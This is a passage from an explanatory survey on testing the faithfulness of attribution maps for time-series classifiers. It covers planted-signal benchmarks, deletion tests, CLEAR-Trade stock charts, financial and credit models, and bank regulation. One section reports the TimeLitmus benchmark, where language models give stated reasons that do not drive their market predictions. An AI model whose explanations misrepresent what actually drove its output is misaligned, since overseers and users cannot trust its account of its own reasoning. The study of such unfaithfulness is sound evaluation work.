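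The researchers also ran a deletion test, replacing high-scored values with new values from the same background process. A steep fall in accuracy was a poor indicator of a good explanation, because the methods that caused the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall.

When Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary image network, the maps distinguished the important channels. When they fed a handwritten digit to the time-series network, the maps were readable with one long channel but harder to interpret with two or 28. They call the mathematical reason an open question. The problem is serious for anyone who reads a time-by-channel grid, but it matters less to a user who only wants to know which time windows counted, because adding up the channels hides the error.

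### Temporal saliency rescaling

The same paper proposes a remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, which works on top of an existing attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution for the original series.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the attribution again and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. This sum is the step's time score. Repeat for every time step.
3. At each time step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel scores.
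4. Multiply each time score by the matching channel score.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for the convolutional network on two layouts.

| Method | Block in the middle | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradients with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling clearly improved the gradients, but these areas are not corrected for the size of the signal. If more than 35 per cent of the values are informative, as in the normal version of these layouts, random scores would also have a precision above 0.35. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, which both add noise to the input.

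Without a threshold, rescaling one of these series takes 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 attributions. A faster version masks each time step once and each channel once, which takes 100. But if a network used the price on day 5 and the volume on day 20, this version would give high scores to both days and both channels, and therefore also to the volume on day 5 and the price on day 20. Tests with rectangular blocks cannot reveal this error, because every channel in the block matters at every time step.

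*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023), a later test, found less benefit from rescaling. It used 60 datasets with one channel and 60 with several, generated following the 2020 design. Slightly more of the top-ranked values lay inside the signal with the plain methods than with the rescaled ones. Rescaling increased the share of the total score inside the signal for some methods and reduced it for others. Two of the four rescaled methods were SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which may explain part of the difference between the two tests. All the methods found the signal less well in series with several channels.

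### When planted signals and deletion disagree

In June 2025, Baer and colleagues compared planted-signal and deletion tests on the same explanations. Their eight datasets use single-channel series of 150 steps and four kinds of signal: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend. In four datasets, the signal is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it lasts 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0. The team explained a residual network and InceptionTime with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Both classifiers were at least 90 per cent accurate, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different strength, where its accuracy was 72 per cent.

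The explanations matched the known positions better for class 1, the stronger or longer signal, in seven of the eight datasets. But their degradation scores from the deletion test were better for class 0 in six of the eight. The correlation between the two measures, calculated separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

The design of the datasets should itself produce differences between the classes. Deleting half of a 60-step sine wave can leave a 30-step wave, which is exactly what defines the other class. Deleting part of a 30-step wave can never produce a 60-step one. The deletion test should therefore have a larger effect on long signals. These results are for integrated gradients, with zeros as the replacement in the deletion test:

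| Network and signal | Known positions: short | Known positions: long | Deletion: short | Deletion: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime, pulse | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| InceptionTime, sine wave | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Residual network, sine wave | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 | −0.03 |

The first row fits this prediction, but the last row contradicts it. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a degradation score of 0.74 means the probability of "short" averaged at most 0.26 as the test deleted the highest-scored steps. The residual network therefore tended to assign damaged short waves to the "long" class. Its training data contained no series without a wave, and "long" may have been its default. This would also explain why deletion had so little effect on long waves.

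The reversal came mainly from the residual network, whose average degradation score was higher for class 0 on all six datasets without level shifts. InceptionTime's was higher for class 1 on four of the six, in agreement with the known positions. Much of the conflict in this study therefore seems to reflect how one network classifies damaged series rather than the quality of the explanations.

This does not explain the weak correlations within each class. Even among series of the same class, explanations that found the planted signal did not reliably do better in the deletion test. That is a good reason not to use deletion scores as evidence that an explanation has found the right place, although the planted positions may not be the right place either.

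### Does an accurate network use the whole signal?

A planted-signal test measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the whole signal and on nothing else. In their criticism of the 2020 benchmark, Turbé and colleagues point out that high accuracy does not guarantee this. They also object that the benchmark adds a constant to the series, which lets a network classify a series by its average without learning any pattern over time.

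A network can, for example, recognise a 60-step level shift from the jumps at its two ends. Suppose it uses only the first five and last five steps of the shift, and a faithful attribution gives high scores to those ten steps and ranks the other 140 at random. The area under the precision-recall curve is then about 0.57, or 0.28 after correction. An attribution that marks the whole shift scores 1, although the network uses only ten of those 60 steps.

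Baer and colleagues tested two networks on level shifts of different length, and both classified every test series correctly. But for the longer shift, five of the six combinations of network and attribution method had a negative corrected area. Baer and colleagues suggest that attribution methods concentrate on the points where the level changes. This would explain low scores, but these scores were worse than chance, which means the attributions tended to rank the background above the signal.

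The way the data were prepared may be partly responsible. The paper describes standardising the series, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the researchers did this separately for each series, the planted signal also changed the values outside it. A shift of height 2 raises the mean by 0.4 if it lasts 30 steps and by 0.8 if it lasts 60. After standardisation, the background averages about −0.31 for the shorter shift and −0.57 for the longer one. A network could then usually tell the classes apart from the background alone, and a faithful attribution would highlight steps outside the planted signal.

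Experiments confirm that networks can ignore signals that researchers plant. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed relevant objects at the centre and edge of artificial images. Their network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) describes artificial series in which both a planted pattern and the background indicate the class. Several explanation methods suggested that a convolutional network relied mainly on the background. This evidence is weaker because it depends on those methods being right.

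In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object more generally that a fixed correct answer for each input doesn't account for which model is being explained. If one network uses the start of a signal and another uses the end, a given map gets the same score for both, although it can't be equally faithful to both.

For the same reason, a method could score well by finding the signal without using the network. This applies to ShapeX, so its high scores on planted signals are better evidence that it finds class information than that it is faithful to the network.

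### Making the known answer more reliable

One approach is to design data that the network cannot classify from a simple average of the signal. Turbé and colleagues' artificial series have six channels and 500 time steps. Two randomly chosen channels each contain a 100-step sine wave with a frequency between 10 and 50 hertz, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60 hertz. The network therefore has to measure frequencies and combine information across channels.

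Even so, a network does not always need the whole signal. If one frequency is 45, the sum reaches 60 for 36 of the 41 possible values of the other, so a network could guess the class from that wave alone with 88 per cent accuracy. A wave of 30 hertz also completes six cycles in its 100 steps, and one or two cycles might be enough to estimate its frequency.

Huang and colleagues designed their four artificial datasets so that marking extreme values, as TimeX++ tends to do, does not always work. In real heart traces, informative features such as the P wave need not be higher than their surroundings. The classes in the artificial datasets depend on the type or number of planted patterns. If a series belongs to a class because it has fewer patterns, though, part of the evidence is the absence of a pattern, which no set of marked time steps can show.

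Another approach is to set the network's weights by hand. *AttributionLab* does this for a 17-layer image network that counts pixels of particular colours, so every relevant pixel has the same known effect on the class scores. An attribution method that fails on this network is unreliable in at least one case, but a method that passes may still fail on trained networks, which work less neatly. In their 2026 user study, Baer and colleagues simulated the classifier instead, so its decisions matched the planted signal by definition.

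A third approach measures what a trained classifier uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, start with computer-generated drawings of birds. They convert each outline into a time series by recording the distance from the bird's centre to each point along the edge. To measure how important a wing is, they remove it from the drawing, convert the new outline and record the change in the classifier's output. The training data includes drawings with missing parts so that the altered series stay within the training distribution.

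Each attribution was scored by its similarity to the measured effects, with 1 being a perfect match. RISE, which averages the classifier's outputs over many random masks, scored 0.52, and LIME scored 0.44. Two versions of a Shapley method that scores windows got 0.39 and 0.42, while KernelSHAP, which scored every time step separately, got only 0.007. The classifier was not a deep network and was only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.63, but the comparison is still valid because the correct answer comes from the classifier's own behaviour.

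However, this answer defines a part's importance as the effect of removing it alone, so redundant evidence, such as windows A and B in the earlier example, gets no credit. A Shapley method that divided the credit between two such parts would lose points because it measures contribution instead of necessity.

### The xaitimesynth package

Researchers have mostly written their own code for planted-signal tests, which makes results hard to compare. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a free Python package that standardises these tests. The user chooses a background for each class, such as random noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and adds a signal such as a peak, a trough or a pulse. The signal can appear at a fixed or random position, in one channel or several. The package generates the series and records where each signal lies.

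The package also includes eight measures for comparing attributions with the positions of the planted signals. They include the corrected area under the precision-recall curve, the share of the total attribution that lies inside the signal, and a check of whether the highest-scored step lies inside it. A short settings file can describe a whole dataset, so other researchers can reproduce it exactly. The package does not compute attributions or run deletion tests, and users have to supply their own classifier.

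Baer warns that the generated data may contain unintended differences between classes, which a classifier could exploit instead of the planted signal. Users can test for this by replacing the signal in the finished test series with neutral background values. If the classifier still does better than chance, it is probably using information outside the signal. Users can also shorten the signal gradually to see how much of it the classifier needs. If accuracy stays the same when only the signal's edges remain, an attribution should not be scored lower for marking only those edges.

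## Stock prices and other financial series

In real market data, nobody knows which days a correct explanation should highlight, or whether the past month contains any evidence about the next day. Banks and investors still want explanations because they act on forecasts and have to justify their models to regulators. CLEAR-Trade, the source of the 30-day stock example, was an early attempt to provide them.

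### How CLEAR-Trade colours a month

For their 2017 demonstration, Kumar and colleagues divided three years of S&P 500 data into 30-day series. They trained a convolutional network on 90 per cent of the data and kept the rest for testing. The network's last layer has one filter per class, and averaging a filter's output over time gives that class's score, much as in networks with class activation maps.

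CLEAR-Trade turns a decision into a chart in four steps:

1. Take the last layer's output for "rise" and project it back through the network to the input, reusing the learned filters and undoing the pooling. The result is a response map, R(t | rise).
2. Do the same for "fall".
3. At each point, pick the class with the larger response.
4. Colour the point. The hue shows the winning class, green for "rise" and red for "fall", and the brightness shows the size of the winning response.

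The published charts colour the index line in this way, along with a table of each day's prices and volume. Unlike a plain heat map, the chart links each window to a class. But it hides the losing response, which matters when the two classes are nearly tied. Suppose the class scores are the sums of these responses:

| Day | Response for "rise" | Response for "fall" | Colour | Brightness | "Rise" minus "fall" |
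|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.80 | 0.81 | red | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| 28 | 0.70 | 0.72 | red | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 29 | 0.60 | 0.62 | red | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | green | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Sum | 2.40 | 2.15 | | | +0.25 |

The chart shows three bright red days and one dark green day, yet the network predicts "rise". The red days favour "fall" by a total of only 0.05, and day 30 decides the outcome. Increasing the response for "rise" on day 27 from 0.80 to just 0.82 would switch the day from bright red to bright green. Colouring each day by the difference in the last column would avoid both problems.

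The projection back to the input is another weak point. Kumar and colleagues do not show that the projected responses still add up to the class scores. Guided backpropagation, which sends signals back through a network in a similar way, often failed the random-weight check described earlier.

### The claim about the last four days

Kumar and colleagues report that the network mainly used the last four days when its predictions were correct, and data from nearly three weeks earlier when they were wrong. They also report that most correct predictions relied only on the opening, highest and lowest prices, while wrong ones also relied strongly on trading volume. They consider the emphasis on recent days intuitive because recent trading should affect the index more than older trading.

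That makes the charts plausible, but the paper has no deletion test, no comparison with another explanation method, and no count of how many charts showed each pattern.

It does not give the number of test series either, only an accuracy of 61.22 per cent. This could be 30 correct predictions out of 49. The 95 per cent range would then be about 47 to 74 per cent, so the network might have been no better than a coin toss, and the claim about wrong predictions would rest on at most 19 charts. Sixty out of 98 would also give 61.22 per cent, with a range of about 51 to 70 per cent. But three years contain only about 750 trading days, so even if a new series started every day, a tenth of the data would be about 73 series, fewer than the 98 needed.

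If the index rose on most of the test days, always predicting "rise" would be a better comparison than guessing. For example, if it rose on 55 per cent of them, that prediction would be right 55 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report the share of test days on which the index rose.

Some of the patterns have other possible explanations. Early and colleagues found that the way a network extends a series beyond its ends can create a false signal there, which could affect the last four days. The claim about prices is also odd, because the class depends on whether day 31 is above or below the level on day 30, which makes the closing price the natural reference point. A day's four prices are so closely related that a network can substitute almost any one for another, so the division of credit between them may mean very little.

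Kumar and colleagues also infer from the paler colours that the network was less confident when it was wrong. But brightness shows the strength of the winning response, not the probability. Two strong, equal responses would produce a bright colour and a probability of 50 per cent.

All these claims could be tested:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The last four days drove correct predictions | Replace the price changes on those days with average ones, and compare the effect with that of replacing other four-day windows |
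| Wrong predictions used older data | Measure the share of the response in each window for every test series, then randomly reassign the labels "correct" and "wrong" to see how often chance produces an equally large difference |
| Volume misled the network | Swap volumes between series, leave the prices alone, and check whether this corrects the wrong predictions |
| The map reflects what the network learned | Repeat the analysis with random weights |
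| The method finds the right days | Make the class depend on the price change on day 12, retrain the network and see whether the map highlights day 12 |

In the second test, a map with equal responses everywhere would put 13 per cent of the total on the last four of the 30 days. If the series start one day apart, neighbouring ones share 29 of their 30 days, and a single crash can appear in 30 consecutive charts. The researchers should therefore reassign labels in blocks of neighbouring series to allow for this overlap.

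If the pattern held, a trader could see before day 31 that the network was relying on old data and ignore its prediction. To show that it holds, researchers would have to choose the rule on one period and test it on a later one. *The Price of Thought* (2026), which evaluates trading by language models, warns that searching historical data until a favourable result appears can invalidate ordinary statistical tests. Looking through coloured charts for a pattern carries the same risk.

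Even a perfect map would not make CLEAR-Trade's forecasts reliable. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) argues that past trading alone cannot predict an index that also responds to outside events, so an analyst might be satisfied with CLEAR-Trade's explanation even though the prediction is questionable.

### Prices and returns

A network can take market data as a series of prices or as a series of returns, the changes from one day to the next. The two series produce different maps even though they carry the same information. Suppose an index closes at 100, 101 and 103 on days 28 to 30, and the score for "rise" is the total change over these days, which is 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses changes in points instead of percentages.

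| Day | Close | Change | Credit to change, baseline 0 | Credit to price, baseline 0 | Credit to price, baseline 95 | Credit to price, baseline 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100 | – | – | −100 | −5 | 0 |
| 29 | 101 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 103 | +2 | +2 | +103 | +8 | +3 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every column adds up to the correct score. With changes as the input, days 29 and 30 both count towards a rise. With prices as the input, day 29 always gets zero, because its price raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount. Depending on the baseline, day 28 appears to be overwhelming evidence against a rise, mild evidence against it, or no evidence at all.

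A price of zero would mean that every company in the index had become worthless, so the classifier's response to it is of no interest. A long-run average such as 95 is a possible price, but replacing only the close on day 30 with it would create a one-day fall of about 6 per cent. A deletion test would then mainly measure how the classifier responds to crashes.

A return of zero is ordinary, and the network's training data probably contains many of them. Setting the change on day 30 to zero leaves the index at 101. Setting the change on day 29 to zero also lowers the price on day 30, from 103 to 102, because deleting a return removes that day's movement from all later prices. Deleting a price changes only that day's level, but it adds two artificial movements.

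Returns with a baseline of zero usually suit a classifier of market direction. For a classifier that detects calm or turbulent markets, returns sampled from real months are a better baseline, as in the earlier calm-market example. Trading volume needs its own baseline, such as a typical volume for that part of the year, because zero volume means the market was closed.

In *User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models*, Palagin (2026) explained predictions from bank transactions using integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The amounts had been rescaled separately for each client, so a zero amount represented that client's typical transaction rather than no transaction. Currency was rated most important in predicting which clients would acquire certain bank products, and Palagin inferred that foreign-currency transactions go with holding those products.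 But the analysis covered only 16 clients, and about 0.3 per cent of clients acquired any given product, so a random sample of that size would probably contain no buyers. Palagin reports no faithfulness test.

### Faithful maps of noise

Daily returns are very hard to predict, so a network can easily learn patterns that occurred by chance. If all 150 numbers in the stock table were unrelated to the next day's movement, seven or eight of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test on average. A network that relied on those numbers could do well on its training data and fail on later data. A faithful map would correctly highlight them, and an analyst might mistake them for real predictors of the market. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (2021) raises the same concern about models with many parameters and little data.

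A map can also look sensible when the network has learned almost nothing. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) describes transformers whose price forecasts stay close to the last observed price and whose return forecasts stay close to zero. A faithful map of such a price forecast highlights the last day, which looks like evidence that recent trading matters. If the same forecast were expressed as a return, its map would be almost blank. This does not explain CLEAR-Trade's emphasis on the last four days, because its network predicts direction, not price, but it does show that an emphasis on recent data proves little about what a network has learned.

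Even when a series is partly predictable, several quite different networks may predict it equally well. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of volatility, the size of daily price movements, for companies in the S&P 500 in *Same Error, Different Function*. Volatility is easier to forecast than the direction of prices because turbulent days tend to follow one another. The researchers combined four kinds of network with three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights in training, and trained each combination 13 times.

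The 12 combinations had average errors between 0.575 and 0.591. A simple linear model based on average volatility over several periods had a lower error than all of them, at 0.567. Although the networks had similar errors, they relied on different parts of the past 100 days. According to their Shapley values, long short-term memory networks trained with the Adam optimiser relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to a band of days further back.

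Cortesi and colleagues then gave pairs of networks the same starting weights and the same order of training data, so that only the optimiser differed. The paired networks' predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent. Two networks produced portfolios with nearly the same return for the risk taken, before trading costs, but one required about 55 per cent more trading.

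An attribution map that is completely faithful to one of these networks can be wrong about another, so a single map can't be read as a description of the market. Training several networks and comparing their maps shows which windows all of them use. Agreement would still not prove that those windows help to predict future returns, because the networks could all have fitted the same chance pattern.

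### When the market changes

The relationship between past and future prices can change, for instance after a financial crisis or a change in interest rates. Researchers often compare attributions across regimes, the periods between such changes. In *KASPER* (2025), a stock-prediction system, the Shapley value for the gap between a day's opening and closing prices was 0.016 in one regime, 0.039 in another and 0.083 in a third. The paper interprets this as a shift in the model's focus and suggests that such shifts could give early warning of changes in the market.

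However, attributions can grow without any change in the model's focus. If a model multiplies the gap by 2, a gap of 0.2 contributes 0.4 and a gap of 1.0 contributes 2.0. The attribution becomes five times as large only because prices moved more. Dividing each attribution by the input's distance from the baseline would distinguish larger price moves from a change in focus in a simple model like this one, but would give only a rough indication in a deep network.

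Firms also retrain their models as new data arrive, which changes both the model and the baseline. If the baseline is an average month, two identical months get different attributions when that average changes between training periods. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) warns that explanations pooled from different training periods mix different models and baselines, and so do not describe any single model.

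Some papers treat attributions as evidence about the economy. *RegimeFolio* (2025) uses SHAP to confirm that its models capture "genuine economic relationships". *Dynamic Forecasting and Temporal Feature Evolution of Stock Repurchases in Listed Companies* (Ao, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether Chinese companies will buy back their own shares. It concludes from attention weights and SHAP scores that a low share valuation is the long-term motive and that a sharp improvement in cash flow triggers the decision.

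Those conclusions may be true, but the attributions show only what the model used. A low valuation could help the model because it tends to accompany the real motive. The proportion of companies buying back shares also rose from 2 per cent in 2014 to almost 36 per cent in 2024, so a model could do well partly by recognising which years a company's figures came from.

### Tests on market and credit data

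An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Early work on order books mostly judged explanations by how plausible they seemed. *DeepLOB* (2018) used LIME to highlight influential parts of the book, and suggested comparing them with expert knowledge to decide whether to accept a prediction. *Transformers for Limit Order Books* (2020) plotted attention weights and called their emphasis on the latest entries sensible.

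*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups related channels, cuts each group's history where its statistical behaviour changes and computes Shapley values for the resulting blocks. Kim and Park used it to explain a recurrent network that predicts the next day's S&P 500 return from 20 days of prices, volume and other indicators such as gold and oil. In a deletion test, they removed the highest-scored values first and measured the area under the curve of the increase in prediction error. The area was 5.94 × 10⁻⁵ for their method, 3.70 × 10⁻⁵ for the next-best method and 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ for KernelSHAP.

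This test measures error instead of the change in the prediction, which is a problem when signals are weak. Suppose a network predicts a gain of 1 per cent because of a chance pattern on day 12, and the index doesn't move. Deleting day 12 would reduce the prediction to zero and make it exactly right. A faithful explanation would rank day 12 first, but it would score badly because deleting that day reduces the error. The test therefore favours explanations that highlight useful evidence over ones that reveal fitted noise. Measuring how far the prediction moves would avoid this problem.

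Kim and Park also compare two market regimes, using one example of each. Recent moving averages of the index were the most important block in both examples, contributing −0.009 for a day before a fall of 3.63 per cent and −0.008 for a day before a movement of less than 0.2 per cent. The dollar and oil ranked second in the first example and recent prices ranked second in the second, which Kim and Park interpret as a shift in the model's sources of information. Two examples are too few to show this. Kim and Park also defined the regimes by the next day's return, which the network could not have known when it made its prediction.

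Researchers can get around the lack of a known answer by asking about a quantity they can calculate. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose input is the messages that place, cancel and execute orders, but not the order book itself. They asked whether the network's hidden state nevertheless tracks order-flow imbalance, a measure of how far buying pressure exceeds selling pressure. They could calculate the true imbalance from the data.

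A simple model using the hidden state explained 59 per cent of the variation in imbalance over 500 messages, compared with 1 per cent for an identical network with random weights and 12 per cent for a snapshot of the current order book. The network's design also let the researchers split the hidden state exactly into each message's contribution. In the parts of the state that carried the imbalance, a message's influence halved only after 28 to 66 further messages.

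Mohl and colleagues then changed the hidden state. The further they pushed it towards buying pressure, the higher the probability the network assigned to a buy order coming next. They compared these effects with those of equally large pushes in other directions. The study provides much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map because it combines a known quantity, a random-weight check and an intervention. But the hidden state explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in the price change over the next 25 messages, so researchers can establish how a network tracks the market without finding much that predicts prices.

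Another way to check a finding is to look for the same pattern in the data. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) used Shapley values to measure how a network's forecasts depend on past returns and trades. The paper concludes that the resulting patterns reflect regularities in the data and did not come from the network or the explanation method. This supports the overall patterns but is weaker evidence that the attributions for an individual forecast are faithful.

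In credit scoring, explanation methods can agree on which inputs matter but not on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a combination of models that predicts loan defaults. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, and SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. The main reason a lender gives an applicant could therefore depend on the method used. The comparison doesn't show which method was right.

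### A deletion test on sales forecasts

Weekly habits and promotions make shop sales more predictable than share prices. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) trained a single convolutional network on 174,685 series of daily sales from a grocery chain. The network reads 90 days of sales and promotions and forecasts the next 16.

Kechyn's main method starts with baseline values and restores named groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when the method restores it, so the contributions always add up to the full forecast. But each contribution depends on the order, as it did with the two abnormal heartbeats. Kechyn acknowledges this and uses a single order, whereas Shapley values average over all possible orders.

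Kechyn tested faithfulness on 30 randomly chosen series by comparing deletion of inputs in order of importance with deletion in random order. Deleting the most important inputs first changed the forecast faster, with an average gap of 0.217 between the two curves. In an insertion test, restoring the most important inputs first also recovered the forecast faster than restoring them in random order, with an average gap of 0.271. Both results were statistically significant and changed little over five repetitions with different reference data.

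The results varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps between the explanation and a random order followed a normal distribution, the explanation would do worse for about 18 per cent of series in the deletion test and 27 per cent in the insertion test.

The test also seems to have evaluated a different method from the main one. It ranks individual inputs using SHAP with randomly drawn reference data, whereas the main method scores whole groups in a fixed order. The results therefore support the SHAP ranking, which Kechyn had rejected as a way to score groups because positive and negative scores within a group can cancel. The results don't show whether the contributions that add up to the forecast are faithful.

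The same attributions were compared in a sample of 40 series with both promotion days and ordinary days. In the median series, they were almost equal on the two kinds of day, with a ratio of 1.02. The mean ratio was 2.70 because a few series had very high ratios. Always citing promotions in explanations to managers would therefore be wrong for most products.

### When the stated reason does not drive the forecast

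Language models can predict how a share price will react to news and explain the prediction in words. Checks like the one by Kim and colleagues can show whether a written stock narrative matches a set of attribution scores. *TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the prediction changes when the stated reason changes.

In the finance part of Gong and colleagues' benchmark, a model is given a price history and a news event, and predicts a strong rise, a weak rise, a weak fall or a strong fall. The researchers created pairs of questions that differ only in the price history or only in the news, and that should have different answers according to rules from financial research. For example, good earnings news should raise a share's price less if it has already climbed.

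The researchers record how often a model's explanations mention the factor that changed. Among those pairs, they then calculate how often both predictions match the expected answers, which they treat as support for the explanation. These are the results for five of the ten models they tested:

| Model | Price history changed: mentioned | Supported | News changed: mentioned | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
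| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | 30% | 98% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 55% | 13% | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 4% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 16% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen-Plus | 23% | 9% | 100% | 61% |

The models almost always mentioned the news when it changed, but support ranged from 5 to 61 per cent. Random guessing would get both answers right in about 6 per cent of pairs. In one pair, a share had fallen 10 per cent in both questions, but an analyst downgraded it in the first and upgraded it in the second. MiniMax-M3 described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but predicted a strong fall both times.

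That example is clear evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the prediction did not respond to the stated reason. The percentages are harder to interpret. If a model's answer changed from a weak fall to a weak rise when the benchmark's answers were a strong fall and a strong rise, the pair would count as unsupported, even though the news affected the prediction. Low support can therefore mean either that the factor had no effect on the prediction or that the predicted reaction differed in size from the benchmark's. Counting how often the answer changed at all would distinguish the two.

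The task is possible, since three people got both answers right in 53 per cent of pairs with different price histories, compared with 20 per cent for the best language model on the same questions. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better. A similar test would work for window maps. If a map attributes a prediction to the last four days, researchers can replace them with four realistic days that favour the opposite prediction and check whether the model's prediction changes accordingly.

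### What regulators ask for

Kumar and colleagues presented CLEAR-Trade as a way to use deep learning under strict financial rules, and wrote that companies must by law explain every decision to their customers. These duties apply to decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, not to forecasts of a stock index. For most other models, the relevant rules govern how a bank manages the risk that a model is wrong.

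In the United States, these rules changed in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced new guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance takes a risk-based approach and replaces the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

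The new guidance sets no enforceable standards or detailed requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. It is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it covers conventional AI models but not generative or agentic ones. A deep classifier of price histories would therefore fall under it, while a language model that writes the explanation would not. Banks must still manage the risks of such language models under their general obligations, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the agencies plan to request information about how banks use them.

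International bodies are considering how much explanation to require. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as how far a model's output can be explained to a human, and says deep-learning models are often difficult to explain. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the paper argues that applying existing rules strictly would in effect bar the most advanced models. It proposes requiring more explanation for critical uses than for internal tools such as chatbots.

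Under rules like these, a window map could be part of the evidence that a bank has examined its model, provided the bank also reports the baseline, the tests and how much the map varies between training runs. Maps can be particularly useful for finding faults. For example, auditors used TimeSHAP's high scores for customer age to find false fraud alarms about older people. But a map of individual decisions cannot show that a model will keep working when the market changes. That requires tests on later data.

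A map also cannot prove that a model always obeys a rule. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes a common requirement that a larger exposure, such as a higher balance or a longer delay in payment, must never lower a customer's risk score for any possible input. A single slope with the wrong sign is enough to show that a model breaks this rule, but a violation could still exist after thousands of maps have shown the right signs. Designers can guarantee that the rule holds by building it into the model.

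A customer who has been refused a loan needs more detail than window scores provide. The scores can show that months 3 to 5 counted most against the application, but not whether the problem was a missed payment, a high balance or an unusual purchase. A time-by-channel map could narrow this down to, say, the balance in month 4. The lender would still have to lower the balance and run the model again to check whether the decision changes.
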